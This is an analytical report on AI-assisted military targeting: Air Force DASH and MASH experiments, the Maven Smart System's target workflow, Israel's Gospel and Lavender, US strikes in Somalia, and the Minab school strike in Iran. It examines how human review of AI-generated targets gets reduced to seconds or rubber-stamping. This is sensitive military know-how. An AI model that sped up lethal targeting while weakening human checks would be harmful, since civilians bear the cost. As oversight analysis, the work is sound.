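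Battle managers seem to want the tools. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist with the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that participants would have liked them "tomorrow", though she called them imperfect. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH 3, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. An officer who builds on such a draft has to find and fix the other 20%, and may anchor on a plan that needed replacing.

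### Chained tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH, the first with Space Force personnel as operators. One company's tool recommended actions, a second's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the courses of action. Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, says in Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the software.

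That works out at about ten minutes a tasking. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice, but it probably reflects the practical gain better than the DASH 2 comparison, in which the software generated plans about 120 times faster than people did. The pace depends largely on people once they have to read the plans and choose between them.

Chaining tools lets errors accumulate and makes them harder to trace. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time, with independent errors that no later step corrected, the final plan would be right about 91% of the time. At 90% each, it would be right about 73% of the time. Henley reports that operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. This is convenient but could make it harder to tell which tool had introduced a mistake, so the display would need to show where each step came from.

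Some of the resulting plans also need another commander's approval. Ohlund notes that an air battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares a "menu of decisions" for the commander who can, who relies on the battle manager to have caught any problems with it.

Accuracy results for MASH had not appeared when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) covered it, and Ohlund said the analysis was continuing. A further DASH followed, which the Air Force described in September. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, a useful test of any filter that depends on those rules. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no figures for speed or accuracy. It quotes Ohlund on giving crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The percentage of valid options will be much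 harder to calculate for such problems.

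## Maven Smart System in the targeting cell

Staffs at every US combatant command now use the Maven Smart System in real operations, whereas the DASH tools were prototypes. A combatant command is one of 11 top-level American headquarters, each responsible for a region or for a function such as transport. Maven, developed by Palantir, shows data from many sources on one map. It helps the targeting cell, the group of analysts and officers who prepare attacks, to find targets, choose weapons and send orders. The cell may have days to study one target and minutes for another, but when the software produces thousands of targets, the time for each can depend more on how many are waiting than on how urgent that target is.

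The name Maven refers to a project, a programme and a software system. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone and satellite footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, later took over much of that work as a programme called simply Maven. Staffs use the results through software called the Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, once led the project. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he explains that it was started because people who stare at a screen for 16 hours get tired and miss things.

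### One target, from image to fire order

Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher beside a road, and an Army corps has rockets that can reach it. The corps's fires staff, who coordinate artillery, missiles and air strikes, work closely with the operations section. Headquarters divide the work in different ways, but a typical sequence would be:

| Step | What happens to the launcher | Who acts | Who holds authority |
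|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | The image joins drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units | Intelligence and operations | The commander sets priorities for collection |
| Detection | A computer-vision model marks a shape as a probable launcher | The software, with a model that users selected | Nobody has decided anything yet |
| Confirmation | An analyst compares the shape with other evidence and accepts or rejects it | Intelligence | The intelligence section vouches for the identification |
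| Weapon matching | The software lists units and weapons that could reach the launcher, and an officer picks one | Fires and operations | They recommend but can't approve the attack |
| Legal and collateral-damage checks | Staff estimate the harm to civilians, and a lawyer considers whether the attack would be lawful | Fires, intelligence and legal | The lawyer advises the commander |
| Approval | Someone approves the attack, refuses it or asks for more information | Operations presents the case | The commander or a named delegate |
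| Fire order | Maven sends the target data and the order to the artillery | Fires | The firing unit acts on the commander's approval |
| Damage assessment | Analysts study new images and store the result | Intelligence | The commander decides whether to attack again |

The first step takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, cited in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that officials put the text alone at about six million pages a day. No cell can read that much, so analysts mostly look at what the software has picked out. If the model fails to mark the launcher, none of the later checks will catch the omission, because they all begin with a detection.

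Confirming an object on the screen takes very little effort. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley turned an object into a detection and moved it into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click". The clicks record that somebody accepted the object, but not how long that person looked or whether they compared the image with a second source.

The software can match weapons to targets by working out which weapons are available and how long they would take to arrive, according to Hvylya. Operators then use a screen called the Target Workbench to approve or reject targets, put them in order and send the orders. The choice of weapon affects the collateral-damage estimate that follows, because a bigger warhead endangers more people nearby. If the cell changes the weapon late, it has to repeat the estimate, which is easy to forget when the software makes the change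 quick.

The lawyer relies on the work of everyone earlier in the chain. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the object is, who is near it, what the weapon will do and what the commander expects to gain. If the analyst has mistaken a crane for a launcher, the lawyer can correctly assess an attack on a launcher when the target is really a crane. DefenseScoop's account of Stanley's demonstration goes from detection to a course of action and on to the attack without mentioning a lawyer. Units may still carry out the legal check, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists narrowing the candidates to lawful targets among the things the Army practises with Maven. But the demonstration gave the public a poor idea of when that check happens.

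Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that once a person approves an attack, Maven can send the order directly to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the software that controls Army and Marine artillery. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) thinks it would be "a big deal" if staffs began to run targeting from Maven instead of using it to find targets that they then hand over for human review. The Army seems to have partly made this change for artillery already, although a human still approves each order.

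Maven was partly intended to bring intelligence and operations together. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who drove the project, wanted to bypass the intelligence bureaucracy and deliver AI straight to operations. The old handover between the two sections was slow, but it ensured that a second office had studied the target before anyone planned to hit it. When both sections work from one screen, a commander who wants that separate review has to insist on it.

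### How XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use

XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, was in Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2020 its commander, Gen. Michael Kurilla, told his staff he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to C4ISRNET. The corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In a conference speech covered by MeriTalk (2024), Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, who later joined the corps, said the exercises began with the fairly narrow aim of searching images of a wide area for possible targets and passing them digitally to a unit that could fire.

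Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but that by 2022 Maven was central to how the corps handled targets. According to Probasco, whose team interviewed participants and watched one exercise, developers improved the system in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, which started with simulations and went on to live rounds fired at practice targets. Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers, taught them the software and noted what annoyed them. The corps could drop a supplier whose product disappointed, and it sometimes gave two suppliers the same task.

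This is a much better way to fit software to its users than the Army's approach to Patriot. Kurilla judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, which was a sensible but incomplete measure, because a cell can become more efficient and still choose the wrong target just as often.

Cogbill said that by 2024 the corps could complete a digital target pass in under a minute. That time covers the handover to the firing unit and does not measure how long the analyst, the lawyer and the commander had spent on the target beforehand.

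### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, showed it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which is widely seen as the most efficient in American military history. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The best-known claim about Maven, that 20 people did work that took 2,000 in 2003, is a less careful version of her account.

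That wording suggests the two figures count different things. The 20 are the members of a cell, while the 2,000 appear to include a much larger staff that supported one. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, also helped the corps by working on the software, and some of their engineers were present at the exercises. The 20 don't include these companies' staff or the people who ran the satellites and networks.

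The settings also differ, since the corps achieved its result in exercises, while the 2003 cell worked in a war, with real civilians near its targets and an enemy trying to hide. The corps worked mainly with artillery and missiles, which need less coordination than aircraft. Aircraft carried out many of the 2003 strikes and still run on a 72-hour planning cycle. Probasco gives no target counts, times or error rates for either cell, and she considers details of Maven's use unsuitable for publication. An outsider therefore can't tell whether "performance" means speed, volume, accuracy or some mix of these.

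The claim has become stronger as people have repeated it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote in 2026 that 20 people "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000", which sounds as if someone had measured one staff replacing another.

A large saving is still plausible. Without Maven, Army fires staffs had no easy access to satellite images, and people carried requests and approvals forward by hand. But much of the improvement may come from shared data and digital messages, which would have helped even without computer vision, and some must come from nineteen years of progress in networks and commercial satellites.

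The comparison's most important omission for human oversight is what the 2,000 people were doing. Some presumably retyped coordinates and chased replies, work that can be cut without weakening oversight. Others may have noticed when something was wrong. The comparison doesn't separate the two groups, so a commander shouldn't use it to decide how small a targeting cell can safely be.

### What the throughput figures count

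Manson reports that Maven as a whole could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 with them. Language models do a different job from computer vision. In a broadcast interview copied by Stealth Edit Watch, Manson says they can help with everything short of signing off on a target, including pairing it with a weapon. The increase therefore probably comes more from faster paperwork than from better detection of launchers.

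The word "process" is vague in the figure of 5,000 targets a day. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, attributes the figure to an NGA official and presents it as the number of targets that America can "identify and hit" each day. Strike counts from the war in Iran make this hard to take literally. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's statement that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets there in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Even in the first 24 hours, the count was just over 1,000 according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, far short of 5,000.

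A third figure, 1,000 recommendations an hour, is often attributed to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2025), he described a "vision" for Army units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". This was a goal, and it was for human decisions rather than recommendations. Probasco had used nearly the same words the year before.

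| Figure | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | Targets that Maven could process before language models | Manson's account |
| 5,000 a day | Targets that Maven could process with language models | Manson's account |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | An Army goal, described by Whitworth and Probasco |
| About 340 a day | Targets struck in Iran, averaged over 38 days | Calculated from Stanley's total |

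These figures measure different things, so dividing one by another is a poor measure of how fast Maven has improved. The hourly goal would come to 24,000 decisions if a unit kept it up all day, but the unit might need that pace only in the first hour of a large battle. A commander deciding alone would have to make one decision every 3.6 seconds. Twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each decision, which could be enough to dismiss an obvious farm lorry but is very little for deciding that a building contains a command post and no families.

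### The targeter who kept clicking "accept"

GZERO Media also recounts Manson's story of an Army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of Maven but came round to it. He was formally in the loop, but as possible targets appeared on his screen, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the system had flagged them.

A reviewer who accepts nearly every target Maven suggests may well be showing automation bias, but a careful reviewer would do the same if nearly every suggestion were correct. A unit could test for this by inserting known false targets into the queue during an exercise and counting how many the reviewer rejects. It could also compare the reviewer's decisions with those of an analyst who hasn't seen Maven's suggestions.

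The targeter's lack of information seems more troubling than his speed. If the display had shown that the software flagged a vehicle because of its length and a raised launch rail, he could have looked for the rail. Without a reason, he had to judge the image from scratch or trust the machine, and with more targets on the way, trusting it was much quicker. His case illustrates why Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn against assuming that a system strengthens human decisions because its name includes the word "support".

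Probasco found that other Maven users were more demanding and switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. In one case, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse, and they worked with the developers to improve it. These users were judging the model over many images, and a general decline is easier to notice than one wrong detection from a model that has been right all morning.

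After the targeter, a lawyer and a commander could still stop an attack. How much protection they add depends on the information they see. If the commander's screen shows only that an analyst has confirmed the launcher, later decisions rest on that confirmation, even if the analyst clicked hastily.

### How long each target gets

A simple formula gives the average review time:

**review time per output = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ outputs**

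If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift and received 5,000 outputs between them, they would have 14,400 minutes in total, or about 2.9 minutes per output. This is only an illustration, because the 20 people come from one corps's exercise, while the 5,000 targets a day describe a system that the whole US military uses. No public evidence shows that a single cell of 20 has faced 5,000 targets in a day.

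The average is sensitive to who counts as a reviewer and what else that person has to do:

| Assumption | Average time per output |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 5,000 outputs | 2.9 minutes |
| The same reviewers, 1,000 outputs | 14.4 minutes |
| A second crew of 20 covers the other 12 hours | 5.8 minutes |
| Reviewers spend half the shift on other work | 1.4 minutes |
| Only five of the 20 have the training to judge the images | 43 seconds |

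The last row is probably the most realistic, because a cell of 20 also needs people for weapons, orders and communications. A headquarters would need 70 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 outputs within one shift, which would remove much of the saving in staff.

A sensible cell wouldn't give every output equal time. If the 20 reviewers dismissed 4,500 of the 5,000 after a minute each, they would have almost 20 minutes for each of the remaining 500, which is enough to consult another source or telephone another headquarters. This works only if a minute is long enough to tell which outputs need more attention. A wrong dismissal may let an enemy launcher fire, but it won't kill anyone in a house that the software has mistaken for a launcher.

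Adding reviewers doesn't help the person who approves the attacks either. If one commander receives all of those 500 targets during a 12-hour shift, the commander has at most 86 seconds for each. The commander can delegate, approve a whole class of targets in advance, or limit how many the cell may send up. Only the limit protects the commander's own review time, but it loses some of the speed the Pentagon bought the software for.

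### A programme of record

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. The order moved Maven's administration and oversight from the NGA to a programme office under Stanley, and Tom's Hardware reports a 30-day deadline for the transfer. The Army manages the contracts. Feinberg also asked for a study of whether Maven should eventually move to a new office for CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services.

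Officials don't appear to have announced that they completed the transition on time, but funding and the number of users have kept growing. The ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to widen access (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of the NGA's Maven in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the Smart System at about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

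Many of these people never choose a target. Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes plans to add supply, readiness and budget data. Stanley says the system has already replaced "six, eight, ten" others. Staffs will find that convenient, but they will have fewer separate systems to check a doubtful figure against.

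TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that NATO bought Maven for its military headquarters in Europe in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026. Germany and France haven't adopted it for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled it out in April because he found it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. Palantir answers that customers keep full operational control and can run the system without its staff. Descriptions of the US arrangement also differ. Terrill says the government owns the platform, while Stanley calls it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". The arrangement could affect who may inspect or change how the software ranks targets.

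In his memo, Feinberg promises rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. Training may benefit most from Maven's new status as a programme of record. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it didn't have that status. Any Marine Corps command has been able to get accounts since 1 October, and training materials are available on a secure website. The Corps opened this access before issuing further guidance, such as an implementation plan, which it said it would publish separately.

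## AI-assisted targeting in war: Gaza, Somalia and Iran

XVIII Airborne Corps learned to use Maven in exercises, where accepting a bad suggestion wastes a practice round. In Gaza, Somalia and Iran, armed forces have used similar tools against real targets with civilians nearby. Evidence from these wars is patchy because armed forces rarely disclose which strikes involved AI. Most public accounts of the human checks therefore come from anonymous officers, and officials dispute much of what they say.

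### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has been fairly open about the Gospel, one of its two best-known systems. The software analyses intelligence and recommends targets, mainly buildings and other structures, to a human analyst. The military described it on its website in the first weeks of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, had already told an interviewer that Israel once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. Those figures do not show how many of the targets were correct.

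Lavender rates people instead of buildings. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him how it worked. Developers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance records on most of Gaza's population for people with similar features and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

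Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, commanders approved general use of its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. The true rate is also uncertain, since it depends on who counts as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A reviewer who used the same broad definition would have counted some of these employees as correctly marked.

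The error rate also depends on the score a person needs to be put on the list. Lowering this threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the list grows and a larger share of it is probably wrong. A sample taken at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at another. The officers said commanders moved the threshold, and that the number of targets changed with it.

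The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, and it said it does not strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

The two accounts conflict on whether Lavender made predictions. They conflict less than they seem to on the human check, because a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure complete in 20 seconds. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would settle how the check worked in practice, but the military has not published any.

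### Which failings lay in the tool

If the officers' account is right, only some of the failings came from the software:

| What the officers reported | Where the failing lay |
|---|---|
| Lavender flagged police officers, civil-defence workers and militants' relatives whose communications looked similar | The tool |
| It flagged people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant | The tool and its data |
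| Developers trained it on a broad definition of "militant" | People who chose the data |
| The list grew when the score threshold fell | Command policy |
| Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person | Command policy |
| Commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and on some occasions more than 100 for a senior one | Command policy |
| The military often attacked men at home, after a second program signalled that they had arrived | Command policy, made practical by a tool |

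The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. In 100 attacks on supposed junior militants, an error rate of 10% would mean ten wrongly chosen men. The reported limit would have allowed the same attacks to kill at least 1,500 other civilians. That figure is what the limit permitted, not a count of actual deaths, but it suggests that most of the permitted harm would have remained even if Lavender had made no errors.

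Spending only 20 seconds on each review was also a choice. At that pace, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each, they would take roughly 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in a little over ten days. Ten minutes may still be too short to tell a militant from a cousin who now uses his old phone, but the military could have done much more checking than the officers describe, even in the first month.

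The tool did make these policies easier to carry out, because an army identifying junior militants by hand would not find tens of thousands in a few weeks, however permissive its rules.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In Gaza the evidence is testimony about how officers worked. For Somalia there is a count of strikes and deaths, but almost no information about what happened in the targeting cell. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compares US strikes there before and after December 2017. In that month, according to Katrina Manson's history of the project, Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was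 Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the counts, from which the last row follows:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. If each strike had been as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. By that estimate, the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

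The change in how often a strike harmed civilians could be due to chance. The fractions correspond to about nine strikes that harmed civilians in the first period and just over 30 in the second. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, a gap this wide between the fractions would still appear about a quarter of the time.

Maven was also just one of several changes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), the designation removed the earlier rule that commanders needed near certainty about a strike. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and accepted less certainty about civilian casualties. Shabibi also names these changes, along with greater use of private contractors.

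The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones, which makes the comparison even harder. Comparing only the nine months under the new rules with the period after Maven arrived would be fairer, but the numbers would be even smaller.

The death counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents where it considers the reporting fair or US forces have confirmed the harm. US forces have confirmed five deaths. The 104 deaths in the November analysis exceed Airwars' lower figure for the whole campaign, so the analysis probably includes some weaker allegations. Official figures may be too low, because relaxed targeting standards can lead the military to count dead civilians as combatants, as experts told The Intercept in 2020.

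The analysis therefore can't show that AI caused the rise. Shabibi acknowledges this, calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. He finds no evidence that early versions of Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to claims that they did, but the data can't rule out that more civilians would have died without Maven. The data also can't rule out that Maven contributed to the rise, because it was meant to help staffs find more targets, and the increase in strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths.

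An attack in Syria shows more clearly how a detection can lead to a wrongful strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. On Barakat's account, there was a vehicle, so the detection was correct. But the software could not identify who was inside, and its alert brought the vehicle to the attention of a commander in the middle of a raid.

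Early Maven also often made mistakes in detecting objects. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* cites Manson as reporting that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and Bot Mutiny adds that accuracy sometimes fell below 10%. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, so the models may have been more accurate in Somalia.

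### Operation Epic Fury

By 2026 American staffs were using Maven for a whole air campaign. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, in what the US military called Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every 86 seconds. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson for Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the total at 13,500 US strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

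Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans make the final decisions about what to attack. No public evidence contradicts him, but his statement does not cover what those people knew about each target, which turned out to be the main problem at Minab.

On the first morning, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The missiles were part of an attack on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military.

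Satellite images show how the mistake could have begun. In 2013 the school building and the base were part of one compound. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) reports that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An imagery analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and finds an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. An image from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard.

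### Ten years in which to notice

Anonymous American officials have blamed old data almost from the start. Sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings told Cohen and colleagues that Central Command built the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Later reports disagree about how old the intelligence was. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), CNN's sources said in July that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the record of the base, was more than ten years old. The New York Times reported that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures, so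 a seven-year-old image should have revealed a school to anyone who looked closely. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or somebody missed what they showed.

Several offices could have caught the error. Their responsibilities, and what unnamed officials say happened, were as follows:

| Who | What they could have done | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Keep the site's record current | It supplied outdated information |
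| An intelligence analyst | Report changes at the site | The analyst noted them in 2019, in a system separate from the main targeting database |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Supply recent images to confirm the target | Investigators were examining its role |
| Senior commanders | Order a new check of old records | They set aside warnings that the records needed one |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | Map schools, clinics and homes near the target | Cuts had reduced it from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site |

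TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* quotes the New York Times as writing that "many officers would have been responsible" for verifying the data. This may partly explain the error, because officers who share a check can each assume that another has done it.

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* explains that the old intelligence came from two databases, and that the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some Iranian records as out of date. Three sources told CNN that commanders approved some of those targets despite the warnings, and two gave "expediency" as the reason. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first and had not reached all the fixed sites. That order is sensible if unchecked sites stay off the strike list, but these sites were included.

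Minab was a fixed site whose record had existed for years, and the military had had about ten years to notice the fence. A short decision time is therefore a poor excuse for the error, unlike in the Patriot cases, even though the staff may have had only minutes for the target in the final rush.

### Did AI play any part at Minab?

No published official finding establishes that it did. Three different claims are in circulation, and the evidence for each differs.

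One possible explanation is that software misidentified the school as a military building. Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, said in March that nobody could rule this out. It has since become less likely, because the site was already listed in the database as a military facility and no AI was needed to list it.

Another possible explanation is that people trusted Maven to find errors it wasn't checking for. Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, which draws on more than two dozen current and former officials, supports this. People involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. According to The Free Press Journal, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

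If the officials are right, the staff showed automation bias by taking the lack of an alarm as reassurance. That is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in the databases but not on Maven's screen, or if commanders saw them and the staff did not. Ignoring a correct warning is almost the opposite of automation bias and needs a different remedy.

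The third claim is that Maven's speed contributed. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, says that staffs took hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts and that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. Maven made it easier to carry out the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, but the officials also blamed the order itself, which shortened the time for finalising targets.

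Even less information is available about language models. Amnesty International USA notes that the head of Anthropic said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and they have already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests Maven could have helped prevent the strike if someone had asked for such a check earlier.

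### The official position

The US government has neither formally accepted responsibility nor published its findings. Trump first blamed Iran, then later suggested, according to TIME (2026), that another country could have fired the missile. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the military was investigating and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets" (Associated Press, 2026). A preliminary American assessment described in CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* found that the United States was "likely" responsible and had not hit the school intentionally. By June, according to Airwars, officials had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base.

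An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. An independent investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and in July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in mid-October that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest.

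Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights".

At a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, and critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These were arguments, not findings about any particular strike. They are compatible with Cooper's statement, because a person can make the final decision on every target without authenticating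 any of them.

### What staffs do with the time they save

Supporters of these tools argue that they give people more time to think by doing the tedious work. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Critics reply that commanders use the saved time to carry out more strikes.

The same software can produce either outcome. Suppose a staff has 300 hours before a campaign opens and needs three hours to prepare each target, so it can prepare 100. If a tool cuts preparation to 15 minutes per target, the staff could prepare the same 100 targets in 25 hours and spend the other 275 on checks, almost three hours for each target. It could also prepare 1,200 targets and do no extra checking. Whoever decides how many targets the commander wants makes this choice.

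In these wars the critics seem closer to the truth. Israeli officers described longer target lists and reviews that took 20 seconds. In Iran, Maven helped staff prepare targets faster, but the order for a huge first assault left less time to finalise them. The Pentagon had already cut the people whose job was to look for civilians. Somalia is weaker evidence because the rules changed as well. Public evidence is also biased towards failures, since a staff that used its spare hours to remove a school from a target list would probably never appear in the news.

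Commanders can have good reasons to choose more strikes. Destroying missile launchers on the first day may save people whom those missiles would have killed on the second, and surprise doesn't last. This argument is strong for urgent and mobile targets, but much weaker for a fixed compound that could have waited a day and that analysts had put low on their list for updating.

The missing check at Minab would also have taken little time. Spending ten minutes on a recent satellite image of each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 analysts. Some sites would have needed longer, and some schools don't look like schools from above, but this one had a play area visible on Google Earth.

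Commanders could protect that time by making the check a condition of approval. If a target's record is older than a set limit, software could keep the target off the strike list until a named analyst has examined a new image. The databases already had warnings, but people in a hurry could disregard them. A block that only a named senior commander can lift, with a written reason, would at least make the decision to skip the check visible. Fewer strikes would be possible in the opening hours, but the legal duty to verify targets applies however fast the campaign moves.

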